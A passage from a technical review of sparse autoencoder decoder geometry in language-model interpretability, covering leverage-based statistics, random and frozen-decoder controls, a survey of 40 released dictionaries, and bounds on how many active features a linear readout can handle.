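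"What the model learned" could also refer to something simpler than a set of features. Training may make activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the decoder columns may follow. By the previous subsection's estimate, a participation ratio between about 210 and 280, out of 576 dimensions, would explain all the unevenness in the random model's dictionaries. At layer 3 of the trained model, about 145 would be enough. At the most uneven layer, the ratio would have to fall to about 15, which would mean variance concentrated in very few directions. Covariance could therefore plausibly explain the mildest cases, but it would have to be extreme to explain the most uneven layer. Running the covariance-matched control on both sets of dictionaries would separate a change in covariance from finer organisation among the columns.

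The evidence also comes from only one pair of models. All ten layers belong to the same two networks, so an accident of one random initialisation could affect all of them. If the layers were independent, the chance of a difference in the same direction at all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. Borobia and colleagues say they know of no other such pair. A second pair from a different model family would add more evidence than further layers of SmolLM2.

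### Quality scores on random transformers

Random models have also served as controls for the scores that researchers use to judge SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with four variants:

- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
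- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and the output matrix left in place;
- the original model at step 0, before any training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding at every occurrence.

The noise variant is a negative control because a token no longer has a consistent vector, so the input contains nothing to interpret. The main SAEs were TopK SAEs with a load of 64 and k = 32, trained on 100 million tokens.

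To score interpretability, the team sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from passages that activated it. Using only that explanation, the model then judged whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise variant scored near chance. The randomised versions' reconstruction measures were also broadly closer to those of the trained model than to those of the noise variant.

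The overlap did not hold for the smallest model, whose randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons in which trained models did better. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because useful concepts are already sparse in text input.

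The team also calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens, and this did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. The entropy is low if the latent fires on one or a few tokens and high if it fires on many. It rose with depth in the trained models, as latents became less tied to single words, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to explain, so it can receive a high interpretability score even though the model has computed nothing from that word.

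A reasonable defence of the SAEs is that a random network still passes on some of the structure of its input, so an SAE that finds single-token latents may be describing that structure correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. They conclude that the common scores are useful but insufficient, and that studies should routinely include randomised baselines.

The result also suggests why the random SmolLM2 dictionaries are so close to the floor. In a randomly initialised model, every token's embedding is an independent random vector. If most latents track single tokens and their columns follow those vectors, the columns will be close to independent random directions. Nobody has tested this explanation on the SmolLM2 pair, but the variants from Heap and colleagues would make good geometric controls for it:

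- Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything else would show how much of the excess comes from the embeddings alone.
- Feeding noise through the trained weights would show how much unevenness those weights produce without any consistent token content.
- Matching the random weights to the mean and variance of the trained ones would remove differences in scale.

The scale of the random weights may matter. Heap and colleagues found that the step-0 models resembled the trained models less than the rescaled random versions did, and suspect weight norms are the reason. Borobia and colleagues say only that their SmolLM2 copy is randomly initialised. If its weights have the usual scale for an untrained network, it differs from the trained model in weight scale as well as in learned content.

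### SAEs with frozen decoders

The remaining control keeps the trained language model and randomises the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each SAE a random decoder and trained only its other parts. They drew the decoder's columns uniformly from all directions in some runs, and in others from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of the model's activations, then rescaled to length one. The Gaussian version differs from the covariance-matched control above, which uses the covariance of the dictionary's columns.

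A frozen decoder is no more informative as a geometric control than a fresh random draw, because training never changes its columns. It is used to show which quality scores an SAE can achieve without learning any decoder directions.

A "soft-frozen" version allowed the columns to move, but kept each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with F = 73,728 and 500 million training tokens. The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on three tests:

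- **Interpretability, 0.87 against 0.90.** GPT-4o-mini describes a latent, then predicts which passages activate it.
- **Sparse probing, 0.69 against 0.72.** A classifier tries to detect a concept such as sentiment from a single latent, where guessing would score 0.50.
- **Causal editing, 0.73 against 0.72.** Changing latent values should alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and leave other facts alone.

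These headline scores come from different baselines. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder with the activations' covariance, and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen decoder. The text does not say which baseline scored 0.87, though it gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show larger gaps:

| Decoder | Minimum cosine with starting direction | Largest possible cosine with a direction perpendicular to the start | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
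|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen, activation covariance | 1 | 0 | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen, uniform directions | 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. The values in the third column follow from the geometry of the constraint. If a decoder column of length one has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, the part perpendicular to that direction has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

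That allowance gives a soft-frozen decoder considerable room to learn, so its editing score does not show that random directions are sufficient. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature has almost no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, and infer that the columns cannot have aligned with such features. But a column can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, which is 29 times the standard deviation of a random cosine in 2,304 dimensions. Even the strictest version allows 0.31, or 15 standard deviations.

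The strictly frozen decoders are a cleaner test. They do nearly as well as trained ones on sparse probing but much worse on reconstruction and causal editing at this layer. Across all three layers, two in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the methods are equal. Training clearly helps, but the benefit is less visible in probing and interpretability scores than in reconstruction.

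Another objection is that an SAE might represent a concept with a group of latents, so tests of single latents would miss what training contributes. Korznikov and colleagues respond with a five-latent version of the probing test. The best frozen baseline was 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained SAE, a gap they consider marginal. Five latents are still a small group, so this is a limited test of the objection. They present the study as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

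The study also has a third baseline, which freezes a random encoder and trains the decoder. Because the decoder columns are learned, their leverages would show how much unevenness arises when columns adapt to a trained model's activations while random projections determine which latents fire. This control would complement the SmolLM2 pair, which changes the language model but keeps the same SAE recipe.

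After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE in the study had an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, yet most of its decoder columns were still near their random starting directions. A decoder can therefore be close to the Welch floor because its columns have moved very little. If the decoder columns of the SAEs for the random SmolLM2 moved less than those for the trained model, their lower ratios would partly reflect training dynamics. If more of their latents died early, the effect would be similar. Comparing each column with its starting direction would test the first possibility, and counting dead latents on the same text in both models would test the second.

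### Why geometry and quality scores can disagree

A frozen Gaussian decoder with 73,728 columns should have an R_geom of about 1.00003, which is closer to the floor than any released dictionary in the survey. But in the experiments above, it explained only about half as much variance as a trained SAE. Uniform leverages do not help an SAE reconstruct activations if the columns point in the wrong directions.

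Korznikov and colleagues found the same in a synthetic experiment where the true features were known. They built each input from an average of 20 out of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on these inputs. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine above 0.8, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three architectures recovered 7–9%, all with an explained variance of about 0.71.

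R_geom could not have identified the successful SAE in the equal-frequency test with any confidence. The true directions are random, so a dictionary that recovers them all should have a ratio of about 1 + 2/3,200, or 1.0006. A new set of 3,200 random directions that recovers none of the true ones would have the same expected ratio.

Conversely, dictionaries with different geometry can have identical scores for interpretability and sparse probing. Suppose we apply an invertible map A to a model's activations, multiply the decoder by A, and multiply the encoder matrix on the right by A⁻¹. If we also adjust the biases to match, every latent fires on the same tokens at the same strength, so scores based only on firing patterns don't change. But the map can change the cosines and, after rescaling, R_geom, as shown earlier.

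The geometric difference in the SmolLM2 pair is also small in absolute terms. For a dictionary of that shape, the lowest possible root-mean-square cross-talk is 0.0413 when a feature has strength 1. At the trained model's most uneven layer, with a ratio of 1.1351, it is 0.0440. A difference this small could easily disappear in an average over 100 latents, particularly since an SAE chooses its latents with a non-linear encoder. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that when the columns are near-random, the SAE relies mostly on its encoder to select a useful combination for each activation from a very large set of directions.

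No one has yet directly compared geometry and quality on the same pair of SAEs. Borobia and colleagues computed no quality scores for the SmolLM2 dictionaries, and Heap and colleagues measured interpretability on Pythia. EleutherAI has released both sets of SmolLM2 dictionaries, so running the explanation test and the token-entropy measurement on them would show whether the layers with the largest geometric difference also differ in what their latents respond to.

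## Comparing dictionaries across width, layer and model

A decoder's leverages always average d/F, so their raw size mostly reflects the dictionary's shape. In EleutherAI's width series for Pythia-160m, where d = 768, the average is 0.188 in the narrowest dictionary (4,084 columns) and 0.012 in the widest (65,536 columns). Few columns in the narrowest dictionary but nearly all in the widest would have leverage below 0.05, and the same would be true of random columns.

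Therefore, only a dictionary's difference from its matched random control, described earlier, can be compared across shapes. Borobia and colleagues follow this rule throughout their survey of 40 matrices.

Subtracting the control's value is safer than dividing by it, because cv(h) for random columns is roughly √(2/F) and so shrinks as the dictionary widens. From the narrowest Pythia dictionary to the widest, the ratio of cv(h) to the control's value rises about sixfold, from about 14 to about 85. Most of that increase comes from the shrinking control value, since the dictionary's own cv(h) rises only from 0.276 to 0.469.

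### What changes along with width, layer and model

Even with a matched control, two dictionaries that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

| Comparison | What often changes as well | How to limit the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Width | k or L0, the firing rate of the average latent, training per column, share of dead latents | Keep the model, layer, k and training text the same, and count dead latents on the same text at every width |
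| Layer | How activations spread over directions, L0 in JumpReLU SAEs, share of dead latents | Keep the site, width and recipe the same, and compare relative depth, not layer numbers |
| Site | d, for some attention SAEs, and the kind of activation | Report each site separately |
| Model | d, F, number of layers, tokenizer, the model's training data | Look for pairs of models with the same d |

When k is fixed, the average latent fires less often in a wider dictionary, because it fires on a fraction k/F of tokens. In the Pythia series, where k is always 64, that fraction falls from one token in 64 in the narrowest dictionary to one in 1,024 in the widest. He, Shu and colleagues also saw firing rates shift downwards from the 32K to the 128K dictionaries of Llama Scope. If a narrow and a wide SAE train on the same number of tokens, each column of the wide one is trained on far fewer examples.

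The choice of k can change what a TopK SAE's latents represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data made by adding up known shapes, such as circles and spheres. With k near 4, a small group of latents covered each shape. At lower k, unrelated shapes shared latents, and at higher k many redundant latents fired at every point. If a study changes width and k together, its results cannot show which of them caused a difference.

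### The survey of 40 matrices

Borobia and colleagues chose four groups of matrices, each meant to isolate one variable:

| Group | Matrices | d | Load | Variable of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | 11 SAE decoders | 2,048 and 4,096 | 16 | Model size |
| Pythia-160m | 3 SAE decoders | 768 | 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 | Width |
| SmolLM2-135M | 10 SAE decoders | 576 | 64 | Trained or random model |
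| LFM2.5-350M | 16 MLP down-projections | 1,024 | 4.5 | Model architecture |

All 40 dictionaries have a higher R_geom than their controls. R_geom runs from 1.0055 to 1.2018 and cv(h) from 0.090 to 0.469, both above the ranges given earlier for random columns.

The 40 results come from only six language models, so they are not 40 independent pieces of evidence. Sixteen of them are for matrices that are part of LFM2.5-350M, a model that combines convolution with attention, so only 24 results from five models concern SAEs. The paper lists a "JumpReLU-style" recipe among those it covers, but its description of the four groups mentions only TopK SAEs, so it is weak evidence about JumpReLU collections such as Gemma Scope.

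The survey comes from a preprint by one group at the Universitat Politècnica de València. The preprint's first version contained three incorrect formal statements, and the group withdrew two of its experimental conclusions after finding a fault in how the code chose a threshold. None of these errors affects the leverage formula or the decoder measurements. However, the survey was only added in the second version, so outside readers have had less time to find mistakes in it.

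Borobia and colleagues have released their code, so an independent check would take little effort. A script compares the numbers in the manuscript with the saved results, but the researchers point out that it cannot check whether the surrounding sentences are right.

### Width

The Pythia series keeps the model, the layer and k the same. The last two columns of this table follow from d, F and the published ratios:

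| Columns | Load | R_geom | cv(h) | Welch floor | Least mean-square cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,084 | 5.3 | 1.0674 | 0.276 | 0.00106 | 0.00113 |
| 32,768 | 42.7 | 1.0749 | 0.404 | 0.00127 | 0.00137 |
| 65,536 | 85.3 | 1.0734 | 0.469 | 0.00129 | 0.00138 |

R_geom hardly changes as the dictionary widens, and Borobia and colleagues conclude that widening neither improves nor much worsens how well a linear readout can work. This is true relative to the floor, but the floor rises with width. The least possible mean-square cross-talk is 22% higher in the widest dictionary than in the narrowest, almost entirely because the floor is higher. Further widening would add little, because the floor cannot exceed 1/d, which is 0.00130 here.

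The rise in cv(h) is harder to explain. As the section on leverage showed, the widest dictionary must contain some columns with at least about three times the average leverage. Dead columns are one possible source, but testing this requires activations, which the survey did not use.

The column of a latent that died early may still be close to its random starting direction. If the live columns are concentrated in some directions, a random column lies partly in directions that few others cover, so its leverage is high. If 4% of the columns were dead and random, and the rest had 94% of their squared length in half of the dimensions, the dead columns would have about 3.5 times the average leverage. This is close to the 3.3 times in the earlier example, where 4% of columns at that leverage reproduced both published figures for this dictionary.

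Dead columns that nearly copy live ones would not have this effect. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found such copies in Gemma Scope, as they report in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In some dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, between 10 and 100 latents have a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. They checked one of these dictionaries, with about 262,000 latents, and every one of those neighbours was dead across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fire on single digits or letters.

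An exact copy of a column reduces that column's leverage from h to h/(1 + h), a drop of only 1.2% for an average column in the widest Pythia dictionary. A few dozen dead copies can therefore dominate a list of nearest neighbours while hardly affecting cv(h) or R_geom.

Pythia-160m is small enough for a direct test, which would run the same text through all three SAEs, remove the columns that never fire, and recompute the statistics and controls. If cv(h) then stays near 0.28 at every width, dead columns explain the rise. If it still rises, rare but live latents in poorly covered directions are a more likely cause.

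The series covers only one layer and has one SAE per width. The three ratios differ by at most 0.0075, and retraining an SAE with a different random seed might change its ratio by that much. Llama Scope would allow a much larger test, since it has two widths with the same k at every layer and site.

### Layer

R_geom differs much more between layers than between widths. In Qwen3-8B, it is 1.2018 at layer 17, the highest value in the survey, and 1.0178 at the deepest layer sampled. That gap is about 25 times the largest difference in the width series. In all three Qwen models, the ratio is highest at mid-depth and lowest at the deepest layer.

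The other two groups with several layers break the pattern:

| Model | Lowest R_geom | Layer with the lowest R_geom | R_geom at the deepest layer sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0178 | Deepest sampled | 1.0178 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 1.0105 | Layer 3 | 1.0319 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 1.0083 | Next to deepest | 1.0240 |

The survey's minimum of 1.0055 must come from the deepest sampled layer of one of the two smaller Qwen models, since no other group has a value that low.

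SmolLM2 is a more important exception than LFM2.5, whose matrices are not SAE decoders and so could behave differently without contradicting a pattern among SAEs. The Qwen pattern also rests on few layers, with only 11 dictionaries across three models. If the order of the layers were random, a model with three or four sampled layers would match the pattern about one time in six. All three models would match about one time in 200 if they were independent, but they come from one developer and their SAEs were trained with one recipe.

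Results for Gemma 2 2B fit the Qwen pattern. Li and colleagues found much stronger crowding at layer 12 than at layers 0 and 24, and *Feature Geometry* found the largest excess of overlapping pairs in the middle layers. Crowding makes leverages uneven, so the patterns in the two model families may have the same cause. Computing the participation ratio for the Qwen dictionaries would show whether their columns are also most crowded at mid-depth.

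Borobia and colleagues conclude that layer matters far more than width. The evidence suggests this too, but no model in the survey has both a width series and a layer series. The width figures come from one layer of a small Pythia model, and the layer figures from other models at fixed widths. The Llama Scope dictionaries would allow both comparisons within one model.

### Model size

The Qwen dictionaries all use TopK and have a load of 16 at both d = 2,048 and d = 4,096. Comparing them across d therefore holds the activation function and load fixed, but it does not isolate the effect of d. A larger d means a different language model, usually with more parameters and layers, and the dictionary's width also doubles with d, from 32,768 to 65,536. Even the two models with d = 2,048 differ in more than size, because one belongs to the newer Qwen3.5 series.

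The choice of layer can also reverse the result of a comparison between models. Layer 8 of Qwen3.5-2B has an R_geom of 1.170, which is lower than the 1.2018 at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B but higher than the 1.0178 at that model's deepest sampled layer. The larger model therefore appears to have more uneven leverages in the first comparison and less uneven leverages in the second. A comparison of models should use layers at several matched relative depths and report the differences within each model next to the difference between models.

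Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B would be a better pair because they have the same d but differ greatly in size. *Qwen-Scope* includes dictionaries with a load of 16 for both models, so the same random control would work for both. The models still differ in depth and architecture, and k needs checking, but neither d nor F could explain a difference between their dictionaries.

### What the extra latents represent

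He, Shu and colleagues found that wider Llama Scope dictionaries reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity. Several kinds of change could produce this improvement, with different implications for interpreting the latents.

| Change | What happens in the wider dictionary | What activations would show |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several specific latents replace a general one, such as separate latents for different wars | The specific latents divide up the general latent's tokens |
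| Absorption | A specific latent takes over part of a general latent's job | The general latent stops firing on the specific latent's tokens |
| Composition | One latent represents a frequent combination of existing features | It fires when the features occur together |
| New feature | A latent represents something the narrower dictionary missed | It fires where the narrower SAE reconstructed poorly |
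| Tiling | Several latents cover parts of one continuous feature, such as the year | Neighbouring latents fire on neighbouring values |

Absorption happens because SAEs are trained to use few latents. Suppose a model represents "country name" and "France" as perpendicular unit vectors g and s, so the activation on the word "France" is g + s. An SAE with a latent for each direction needs both to reconstruct this activation. A single latent with decoder column (g + s)/√2 can reconstruct it alone, which frees one of the k latents allowed to be active. The country-name latent then fires on other countries but not on France.

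The decoder cannot show that this has happened, because the new column's cosine with g would also be 0.71 if the latent had come from splitting or composition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes this point more generally.

In a TopK SAE, the encoder and the competition between latents determine which latents fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* therefore warns that a decoder column can point in the right direction even if its latent almost never fires.

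He, Shu and colleagues looked for new features in Llama Scope among the neighbours of the historical-catastrophes latent mentioned earlier. They compared 36 latents from three layer-15 dictionaries, 24 of them from the 128K dictionary. The lowest cosine between any two of the 36 was 0.28, while the highest between random directions was about 0.10. The 128K dictionary had a latent that fired only on Brexit. Its closest match in the narrower dictionaries was a general latent for historical movements.

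The team concludes that wider SAEs can learn entirely new features, and that the wider dictionary's latents here are not just linear combinations of the narrower one's. The second claim is literally false if the narrower decoder has full rank, because its 32,768 columns then span all 4,096 dimensions. A more useful test would measure how well a few of the narrower decoder's columns reproduce the Brexit column, compared with how well they reproduce a random direction. The example covers a single cluster at one layer, so it shows that a wider dictionary can have a more specific latent, but not how common new features are.

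Michaud and colleagues studied how SAEs handle features that are manifolds, meaning curved surfaces with few dimensions. Days of the week, for instance, may lie around a circle. In their toy experiments, SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents reconstructed a circle increasingly well because each latent covered a shorter arc. An SAE could therefore use extra latents to tile a common manifold instead of learning rarer features.

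Their model makes this trade-off precise. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If α is less than β, the number of features an SAE discovers grows in proportion to its width F. If β is less than α, it grows only as

F^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.05, quadrupling the width would give only about three times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

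Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs behave this way. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from Gemma Scope, where firing frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But under their formula the slope should be −(1+α), which would make α negative, so these slopes do not support the estimate. Their best evidence against this behavior comes from toy manifolds where the feature's strength also varies. On these, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension, one for each sign.

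R_geom can rule out the most extreme version. If n columns lie in an m-dimensional subspace, their leverages add up to at most m. Let q = n/F be their share of the columns and μ = m/d the subspace's share of the dimensions, with q greater than μ. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz separately to the columns inside and outside the subspace gives

(q − μ)² ≤ μ(1 − μ)(1 − d/F)(R_geom − 1).

This limits any eight-dimensional subspace to about 2,500 of the 65,536 columns (3.8%) in the widest Pythia dictionary, and to about 1,400 (2.1%) in the dictionary for layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. In the simulation, one manifold took 97% of the latents. That could happen in either dictionary only if the manifold spanned a large share of the dimensions. The bound still allows many manifolds with hundreds of latents each.

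Bhalla and colleagues found signs of this milder tiling in SAEs they trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how many latents it took to reconstruct known manifolds, such as years and colours. Reconstruction kept improving as the number of latents rose well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, so the SAEs had spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents. In the manifold of years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

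The team compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). Two measures based on which latents fire together separated the groups most clearly, while decoder cosine failed to separate them. The test was small, but it weakens one argument against tiling, which is that Michaud and colleagues found few very close neighbours among the Gemma Scope columns they examined. Latents that tile a manifold need not be close neighbours.

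### A reporting template

Published figures are enough to fill in most of a report for the widest Pythia-160m dictionary. Filling in the entries marked "to add" requires the checkpoint, its documentation or activations.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | EleutherAI, Pythia-160m, widest dictionary in the series; SHA-256 hash to add |
| Position | Same layer as the other two widths; layer number, numbering convention and site to add |
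| Shape | d = 768, F = 65,536, load 85.3; rank to add |
| Recipe | TopK, k = 64; training text and number of tokens to add |
| Scaling | Every column rescaled to length one; activation preprocessing to add |
| Columns included | All, whether or not their latents fire |
| Average leverage and Welch floor | 0.0117 and 0.00129 |
| R_geom | 1.0734; about 1.00003 expected for random columns; difference 0.073 |
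| cv(h) | 0.469; about 0.005 expected for random columns; difference 0.46 |
| Least mean-square cross-talk | 0.00138 |
| Leverage percentiles | 1st, 50th and 99th, as multiples of the average, to add |
| Crowding | Participation ratio, and the result for random columns with the same covariance, to add |
| Close pairs | Largest positive and most negative cosines, and number of near copies, to add |
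| Dead latents | Share, text, number of tokens and R_geom without them, to add |
| Repeats | One SAE; variation between training seeds unknown |

The leverage percentiles, participation ratio and close pairs are the easiest gaps to fill because they need only the decoder file. The dead-latent count takes more work, but it matters most for this dictionary because it would test the leading explanation for the high cv(h).

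## What decoder geometry says about reading features linearly

The geometry ratio concerns how accurately a linear readout can recover a feature's strength. Often a user only needs to know whether the feature is on, and a reading with some interference is good enough for that if it stays on the right side of a threshold. The natural measure is then the largest number of features that can be active at once with some linear rule still always classifying feature i correctly as on or off.

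Borobia and colleagues make this precise with an idealised model. Every feature is either off or on at strength 1, so the activation x is the sum of the columns of the active features. A linear rule with vector w and threshold θ classifies feature i as on when wᵀx is above θ. The feature is readable at sparsity s if a single rule is correct for every combination of at most s active features. Since w can be any vector, whether a feature is readable doesn't depend on a particular readout.

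### The collision frontier

If a linear rule gives several activations the same label, "on" or "off", it gives that label to every weighted average of them whose weights are positive and add up to 1. So no linear rule can separate activations with feature i on from those with it off if some average of the first group equals some average of the second. If no such averages coincide, a rule exists, by a standard theorem on separating convex sets.

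With the columns φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (1, 1)/√2 from the section on leverage, no linear rule can detect feature 3 once two features may be active together. Feature 3 is off both at (0, 0), where nothing is active, and at (1, 1), where features 1 and 2 are active. Feature 3 alone gives (0.71, 0.71), which lies between those two points on a straight line, so a linear rule that marks feature 3 as off at both points also marks it as off there.

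To look for collisions in any dictionary, write the two averages as

φ_i + Σ u_jφ_j = Σ v_jφ_j,

where the sums run over the other features. Each u_j and v_j is the share of the average in which feature j is on, so it lies between 0 and 1. The u_j add up to at most s − 1, because feature i takes one of the s places, and the v_j add up to at most s. All values within these limits can arise from such averages.

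Only the differences c_j = v_j − u_j matter. They are weights that rebuild column i from the other columns. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the negative ones, ignoring their signs. A collision at sparsity s requires P ≤ s and 1 + N ≤ s, which leads to the collision frontier:

κ_i = the smallest possible value of max(P, 1 + N), over all weights between −1 and 1 with Σ c_jφ_j = φ_i.

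Feature i is readable at sparsity s exactly when κ_i is greater than s. If no weights meet the conditions, κ_i is infinite and the feature is readable no matter how many other features are active.

For the three columns above:

- **Feature 3.** The only way to rebuild φ₃ is 0.71φ₁ + 0.71φ₂, so P = 1.41, N = 0 and κ₃ = 1.41. The feature is readable when at most one feature is active, but not when two may be.
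- **Feature 1.** The only way to rebuild φ₁ is 1.41φ₃ − φ₂, which uses a weight above 1, so κ₁ is infinite. A suitable rule is easy to find: the activation's first coordinate is at least 1 when feature 1 is on and at most 0.71 when it is off.

For the three vectors at 120°, φ₁ = −φ₂ − φ₃, so N = 2 and κ₁ = 3. This agrees with the earlier example, where a threshold worked for two active features but all three together cancelled to zero.

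Finding κ_i for each feature means solving a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with 2(F − 1) + 1 variables and d equations. Borobia and colleagues report 0.32 seconds per feature at d = 200 and F = 400. A Qwen3-1.7B dictionary would need 32,768 programmes, each with 65,535 variables and 2,048 equations. Borobia and colleagues solved the programmes for their own small networks and used a bound that takes less computation for the released dictionaries.

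### A bound from leverage

Leverage gives an upper limit on κ_i, because it measures how small the rebuilding weights can be:

1. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is h_i/(1 − h_i), as shown earlier.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of those F − 1 weights add up to at most √((F − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i)).
3. That total is P + N, and max(P, 1 + N) cannot exceed 1 + P + N.
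4. If h_i ≤ 1/2, the squared weights add up to at most 1, so every weight lies between −1 and 1, as the definition of κ_i requires.

Therefore, for h_i ≤ 1/2,

κ_i ≤ 1 + √((F − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i)).

The preprint's first version left out the condition on h_i and stated the bound for every leverage below 1. Feature 1 in the example is a counterexample. Its leverage is 0.75, so the formula gives about 3.4, but κ₁ is infinite because the only available weights break the limit in step 4. Feature 3 has a leverage of exactly 1/2, and its bound of 2.41 is correctly above the true value of 1.41.

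Borobia and colleagues avoid this error in their published measurements by applying the bound only to the column with the lowest leverage. That column's leverage is well below 1/2 in every released dictionary, because even the average is at most 0.22.

### Why the threshold mostly reflects the shape

Suppose a dictionary has the shape of the Qwen3-1.7B decoders, with d = 2,048 and F = 32,768, and perfectly even leverage. Every h_i is 1/16, so

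κ_i ≤ 1 + √(32,767/15) ≈ 47.7.

Every feature is then certain to be unreadable once 48 or more features are active, even though this dictionary is ideal by the standard of R_geom. One of the SAE's two released versions uses 50 latents per token, which is above that threshold.

Uneven leverage doesn't make the worst feature fail any later, because the average leverage is fixed at d/F. Every dictionary therefore has at least one column at or below that average, and that column's feature fails by the same point. With even leverage and a load of at least 2, the bound simplifies to 1 + 1/√W, where W is the Welch floor. This bound depends only on d and F, and for wide dictionaries it is close to 1 + √d.

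| Dictionary | d | F | Active features at which failure is certain, with even leverage | Operating sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 48 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 68 | 50 |
| Pythia-160m, narrowest | 768 | 4,084 | 32 | 64 |
| Pythia-160m, widest | 768 | 65,536 | 29 | 64 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 36,864 | 26 | 64 |
| LFM2.5-350M, MLP matrices | 1,024 | 4,608 | 38 | None |

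Finding an unreadable feature at the operating sparsity is therefore unsurprising for most of these shapes. Borobia and colleagues say the condition also rules out essentially every feature of the random controls. Qwen3-8B is an exception because, with even leverage, the bound doesn't guarantee any failure until 68 active features, well above 50.

### The gap to a matched control

The survey compares each dictionary's threshold with that of its matched control. The threshold is the smallest number of active features at which the bound guarantees that some feature is unreadable. All 40 released matrices have lower thresholds than their controls, by 4 to 40 active features, and their thresholds range from 13 to 45.

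The gap of 40 must belong to a Qwen3-8B dictionary. Released thresholds are at least 13, so a gap of 40 requires a control threshold of at least 53, and no other dictionary shape in the survey allows a control threshold above 48. The Qwen3-8B dictionary's own threshold is therefore at most 28, which puts its lowest leverage below 18% of the average.

This statistic depends on a single column, so it describes the extreme, while R_geom gives the average. As Borobia and colleagues acknowledge, both come from the same leverages, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. The gap in active features also tends to be larger when d is larger. A report that compares models should also give the lowest leverage as a multiple of the average.

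Borobia and colleagues say the result shows that a released dictionary already has an unreadable feature at a sparsity where a random one is "still safe". The claim about the released dictionary follows from the bound. But the bound does not show that the random dictionary is safe, because a dictionary may have an unreadable feature before it reaches the threshold where the bound guarantees one.

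A random dictionary's exact frontier is probably well below its bound. Its weights from step 1 are roughly normally distributed, with about half of them negative, so P and N are each about 40% of the square root in the bound, not 100%. This limits κ_i to at most about 20 for the Qwen3-1.7B shape and 27 for Qwen3-8B, far below the bounds of 48 and 68. The exact frontiers of released dictionaries will also be lower than their bounds, so the published gap doesn't establish which kind of dictionary fails first.

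A sharper comparison would still avoid linear programmes. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are

c_j = φ_jᵀΣ⁻¹φ_i/(1 − h_i).

A program can check that the values lie between −1 and 1, add up the positive and negative ones separately, and use max(P, 1 + N) directly. For one feature, this takes about as many multiplications as there are numbers in the decoder. Running it on the few hundred columns with the lowest leverage, in both the dictionary and its control, would improve on the published test with little computation.

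### Exact frontiers in small networks

The toy networks described earlier, trained on squared error (the L² loss) or its fourth-power counterpart (the L⁴ loss), show how loose the leverage bound can be. For larger versions with d = 200 and F = 400, Borobia and colleagues computed κ exactly for every feature:

| Network | R_geom | Lowest κ_i |
|---|---|---|
| L² loss | 29.87 | 1.01 |
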